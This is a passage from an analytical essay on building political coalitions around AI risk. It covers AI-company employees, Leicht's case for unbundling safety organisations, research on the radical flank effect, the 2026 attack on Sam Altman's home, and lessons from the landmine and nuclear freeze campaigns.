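Populists who reject AI companies often welcome the people who work for them. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes the group of that name as a $5 million committee of technology workers and unions, set up to counter more than $100 million from the industry. An employee can support a law that her company opposes, and can leave if the company objects.

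Resignations have attracted a lot of attention. Around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get legislators' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and had about six drop in with questions. This attention can't all be attributed to Coxon, because Amodei's essay appeared the same week and the Hugging Face attack was still in the news.

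People who resign can also supply evidence. The non-profits that sued the AI companies in November quote David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, who said the risks were worse than a nuclear power station melting down, as reported in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Robert O'Callahan stopped contributing his labour to the AI race when he left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

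But each resignation also removes someone worried about AI risk from the company. Transformer credits safety-focused researchers inside the frontier companies with securing a significant share of computing power for alignment research. If all of them left, the remaining staff would have less reason to ask for that computing power.

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, is much less sympathetic to safety-minded people who stay at AI companies. Liron Shapira titled an earlier interview with her about working at these companies *Let's Call Out the AI Doom Enablers*. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, he says he increasingly agrees with her case for sending the companies' employees to jail.

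The charge that safety work enables AI companies has some merit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so its reputation for safety helps it hire the people who make its models more capable. A researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. But a movement that wants to jail employees gives them a strong reason not to confide in it. A campaign could ask employees to refuse particular work, such as automating AI research, and still welcome them as witnesses.

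Current employees speak out less than former ones. When Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews about extinction risk, most of the interviewees had already left their companies. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He adds that companies using talk of doom as marketing would hardly discourage their staff from joining in. This is a good point against the strongest version of the hype theory, though such a company may still discourage staff from speaking because it wants to control the message. Over a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement, but its request was mild and two of the largest employers endorsed it.

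Leicht expects many AI company employees to become very rich as their companies sell shares to the public, and to spend some of that money on politics. They could fund a coalition without needing a company's approval. But employees who still hold shares may lose money if a strict law passes, and opponents will point this out. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares before donating and saying so publicly.

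### Three arrangements

A coalition has at least three ways to deal with AI companies.

| Arrangement | What the company gets | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A say in all the coalition's demands | Regular access to technical knowledge | The company weakens the demands, and unions and populists leave |
| Agreement on one measure | A partner for a particular bill or rule | More influence without shared control | The company uses the agreement to improve its image |
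| Pressure from outside | Nothing | Freedom to demand what companies oppose | Less inside information, and perhaps more harm to the most responsive companies |

Full membership for an AI company makes sense in a coalition whose demands the company already supports. It is risky in one that wants a pause or a ban, because the member with the most money and expertise would be trying to avoid the main demand. The company might also offer its partners concessions on other issues. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, Walter Reuther's car workers' union gave less priority to control over new technology in return for employer-funded pensions and regular increases in pay and benefits. Anthropic's proposals in June included wage insurance and a larger safety net. A union might reasonably accept these, but they would not slow AI development.

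AI companies and other groups have already succeeded by agreeing on a single measure. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, as did governors, unions and child-safety groups, and none of them had to admit Anthropic to a coalition. They may be able to do the same with a federal law, which Amodei now argues should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's strategy, strongly agrees. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblower protection would be a particularly useful test of this kind of cooperation, because companies that want public trust should find it hard to oppose, and employees could then tell the coalition whether the companies were keeping their other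 promises.

Pressure on AI companies can come from voters, courts or new taxes. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. Gage describes a proposed "token tax" as a way to get the companies to negotiate.

An older essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm the companies most capable of shame, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their rivals ignored the criticism, the least careful company could take the lead. This is a good reason to prefer laws and lawsuits that cover every frontier company, including those that ignore criticism.

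A coalition can also combine the second and third arrangements. It could work with Anthropic on whistleblower protection while some of its members sue the company, as long as everyone knows which demands are shared. Employees could join as individuals if they disclose any shares they hold in their employers and don't speak for them. Populists would probably accept this more easily than having a company as a member, and the coalition would lose little, because the employees have most of the knowledge it needs.

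## Can separate groups help one another without uniting?

Groups can benefit from one another's work without joining a coalition or even liking one another. Suppose Congress is considering a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. A research group documents cases in which employees kept quiet about a danger, a policy group uses those cases to draft the bill, and a union asks its members to call their representatives. Each group makes the others' work more effective, even if the union has never met the researchers.

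Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which Transformer presents as a model of this kind. The campaign's founders lobbied Parliament while public support grew. But the ban on the trade came twenty years after they founded their committee in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. People who expect superintelligence soon would find that pace far too slow.

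Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the protest researchers at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement's variety works because its groups agree on an overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one. Slower development might come closest to a shared goal, but Hollywood writers who strike over the AI clauses in their contracts can get what they want even if development doesn't slow.

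### Leicht's case for unbundling

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety organisations are too alike to divide the work properly. Most do some research, publicise it and use it to lobby. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht describes two promising strategies that such organisations can't easily combine.

A group concerned about AI risk could ally with workers who fear losing their jobs and press for a large bill that gives both sides something. Or it could become the group that security officials call after someone has used AI to cause serious harm. An ally of organised labour has to sound sceptical of technology and support limits on replacing workers. A security official who hears this may suspect that a plan to prevent attacks contains hidden left-wing labour policy. A group that talks mostly about cyberattacks probably also gives a laid-off worker little reason to join.

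Leicht would like some organisations to pursue each strategy, so that the movement does well however politics changes. He argues that this can't work while outsiders see a single movement, because each organisation is then harmed by the others' failures. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate frontier models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some groups had risked a great deal on it, and Leicht writes that most AI safety organisations suffered when the attempt backfired.

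A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of ten organisations has an independent 5% chance of a scandal or a disastrous bill in any year. Each organisation suffers in 5% of years if the public can tell them apart, but in about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the public can't, because any one organisation's failure then hurts all ten. An organisation that shares its reputation in this way has good reason to avoid gambles, including ones that would have been worth taking. Leicht, for example, thinks that starting an AI safety group for Trump's supporters in 2023 looks like quite a good idea in hindsight.

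Leicht wants more separate organisations that each do a single job and say nothing about most AI issues. Scientists who explain what experts agree on would keep away from contentious bills, since opponents now use those bills to dismiss the scientists as biased. Campaigners could make outrageous claims without a policy adviser losing her next meeting as a result. The organisations would also have to disagree in public, even when it hurts, because that is one of the few ways to convince officials that they are independent. Leicht adds that the differences have to be real, since people rarely believe a pretence.

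Funding may be the hardest part of keeping the groups separate. If one foundation pays for both the labour group and the security group, a journalist can connect them through its grants. Leicht hopes that an organisation known for its work on labour or security could raise money from the many donors who care about those subjects, and so depend less on the few who fund AI safety.

His plan also has a drawback. Truly independent groups may oppose each other's bills, and a legislator who wants to do nothing can then quote one against the other. In the 2026 midterms, Public First and Guardrails Alliance came close to the arrangement he described, yet a public tracker of election spending still gave both the same label. So groups can face the drawbacks of separating and get only part of the benefit.

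### The radical flank effect

Leicht mainly worries about guilt by association, but an extreme group can also make more moderate groups look reasonable. The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones, for better or worse. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984, in a study of donations to American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab, he found that the rise of more radical black organisations brought the moderate ones more money from white donors, contrary to the popular belief in a white backlash.

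Donation data can't establish cause and effect, because a group may turn radical in response to a moderate rival's success. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg therefore ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). The first, on animal rights, had 1,116 American participants, and the second, on the climate, had 1,656. Everyone read about two invented groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims, and gave everyone the same description of the second, moderate group.

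In the climate experiment, for example, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out certain uses of fossil fuels over 15 years or to end all use within one year. The table shows participants' average ratings of the moderate group. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary.

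| Rating of the moderate group | After reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 73.15 | 69.31 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 53.13 | 48.88 | 0.13 |

These effects are statistically significant but small. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that a random participant who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderate group higher than a random participant who hadn't about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained.

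Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, while radical aims made almost no difference. But radical tactics may help less when the aims are also radical. In the animal rights experiment, they raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the first group's aims were modest, but by only 0.05 when it wanted to end all consumption of animals. The difference between those figures was not quite statistically significant, and it was much smaller in the climate experiment. An AI group that broke the law to demand a permanent ban would be radical in both tactics and aims, so the overall average may overstate how much it would help a moderate group.

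Simpson and colleagues point out that their design probably favoured a positive result, since participants read about one group straight after the other and could easily compare them. No one told participants that the two groups were really the same, as a political opponent usually would.

A real protest gives a tougher test. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys by the polling company YouGov, which questioned a nationally representative sample just before the protest and 1,415 of the same people in the two weeks after it. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's early account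 of the study.

That rise alone proves little, because a UN climate conference was in the news at the same time. The researchers therefore checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also warmed to Friends of the Earth, and found that they had. Each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth (standard error 0.05) and 0.09 points more support (standard error 0.03).

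But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If the estimates are in the survey's own scale points, the protest would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third. The rest would have to come from the conference or something else. The first survey may also have prompted people to compare the two groups. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies; the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

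Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British experiment, but its only effect in an American one was to reduce support for the radicals. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and a colleague in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. These findings are compatible if people judge a cause by its extremists when they see only extremists, but prefer the moderates when they see both.

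### Disruption and violence

Blocking a road is very different from attacking a person, practically as well as morally. A disruptive group usually wants publicity for a demand and can stop when it gets its way, a bargain officials can't make with a lone attacker. Just Stop Oil, for example, announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, claiming to have won a ban on new North Sea oil and gas licences.

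Disruption can also draw attention to a neglected subject. Rogers gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then made progress on it. But she warned that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

But a group can become well known without its demand becoming known. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that 83% of 250 people asked in July 2023 had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Ministers also used Just Stop Oil against others, calling the Labour Party its political wing and citing its protests to justify stricter laws on protest. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group had turned the public against climate policy, but they consider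 its effect on the wider movement an open question.

There is less evidence on violence. The invented groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments threw stones or sometimes advocated violence, and the moderates still gained a little support. No participant read about an attempt to kill somebody, so it would be reckless to assume the result applies to such an attempt.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

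Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*, he faced charges of attempted murder and arson, and federal officials called the attack domestic terrorism. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set his preliminary hearing for July, so no court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

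The suspect had written online about extinction from AI, and the press soon linked him to PauseAI. The headline of The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him a likely follower of the group. PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, that none contained an explicit call to violence, and that he had no other role in the group. The Decoder reported that a moderator had warned him in December after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". A later version of the article, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), included PauseAI's denial and left the group's name out of the headline.

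Other organisations also condemned the attack within days. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Stop AI, a separate group with a name similar to Pause AI's, also faced questions. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

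Some of the blame for the attack fell on everyone who talks about the danger of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Yet most of the people who cheered the attack were from outside AI safety. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about it and asking where to donate bail money, while people in the field quickly condemned it.

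The case shows a limit to Leicht's remedy. Separate names, funders and demands can protect one organisation from another's mistakes, but this suspect apparently belonged to no organisation. As in the unilateralist's curse, the more people hear that AI may kill everyone, the more likely it is that one of them will do something terrible. Groups can lower the risk by moderating their forums and refusing to excuse threats. They can also warn potential victims. In November 2025, Stop AI could not find one of its members at home and feared that he might be dangerous, so it alerted the security staff of the major AI companies, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

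Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding an alarm without building a broad movement through which frightened people could act. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. That is a reasonable argument for giving people something lawful to do. But such attacks are too rare for one case to show whether a larger movement would prevent them, and a larger movement would also reach more people who are unstable.

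It is also unclear how much the attack hurt AI safety. Altman himself wrote afterwards that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, though he asked people to calm their rhetoric. Three months later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, so people inside the industry could still voice concern. To measure the attack's effect on public opinion, researchers would have needed a survey like the one on Just Stop Oil, with a first round before anyone knew the attack was coming.

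### Landmines and the nuclear freeze

Two earlier campaigns show what a simple demand can achieve when very different groups support it. One was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations started in 1992. Its single demand was a ban on antipersonnel mines, and by 1997 it had grown to more than 1,000 organisations in about 60 countries. The members divided the work according to what they already did. Mine-clearance teams brought evidence from the field, doctors described the injuries, and veterans could tell generals that armies could manage without the weapon.

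Existing UN arms talks worked by consensus, so a few governments could block a ban on landmines. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside those talks, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

The American nuclear freeze movement grew from a 1980 proposal by the researcher Randall Forsberg that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that year voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Weeks later the House released money for a new nuclear missile, the MX, and in the autumn the Senate rejected the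 freeze.

Historians still dispute what the movement achieved. Ronald Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Some historians give the protesters part of the credit, while others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan's military build-up or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

| | Landmines | Nuclear freeze | Frontier AI |
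|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Thousands of civilians a year | The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | People whom existing products have harmed, but none of a loss-of-control catastrophe |
| Commercial stakes | Small, since a mine could cost a few dollars | Large contracts, with the government as the buyer | The main business of some of the world's most valuable companies |
| Checking compliance | Hard to do fully, but a few hidden mines don't defeat the purpose | Feasible for tests and missile deployments, harder for production | Feasible for large data centres, much harder for what they compute |
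| Value without all the major powers | Considerable | Little | Considerable for present harms, doubtful for superintelligence |

The landmine campaign's structure should also work well for AI risk. Child-safety groups, unions and AI researchers could each support one demand with their own evidence, without merging or agreeing on anything else. The four non-profits that sued the AI companies in November did roughly this, on a small scale.

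The landmine campaign's route to a treaty carries over much less well to AI safety. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but it still did a lot of good, because each minefield a member clears makes the people living beside it safer. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the United States or China might achieve very little, since the danger would come from whoever kept building. But a country that adopts rules on chatbots for children protects its own children whatever other countries do, so campaigners against present harms can copy the landmine campaign more closely than AI safety campaigners can.

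Military need can also undo an agreement. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, even though many armies had considered mines a fairly minor weapon. Governments that expect AI to determine who wins future wars would be under far more pressure to leave an AI treaty or cheat on it.

AI safety is closer in subject to the nuclear freeze campaign, which mobilised millions of people against a catastrophe that had not happened. That should encourage campaigners who have heard that the public won't act on a fear of extinction. But people in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and knew what a nuclear war would look like. Nobody has a comparable picture of losing control of AI, and an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face is a poor substitute because it injured nobody.

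The freeze was also easier to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismometers could detect most underground tests. Inspectors could find a large data centre in a similar way, but they would need access to its computers to tell whether it was training a forbidden model or serving an ordinary one. Researchers who develop ways to check this would help every group that wants a slowdown, including groups they would never join.

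The votes of May 1983 show a risk of simple demands. Members of Congress could please the movement by passing a nonbinding resolution and then vote to fund the MX missile. Similarly, a legislator today could endorse an AI slowdown and vote against every bill that would bring it about. Organisers who can turn out large protests also need people who can draft a binding bill and tell voters which of their legislators' votes matter.
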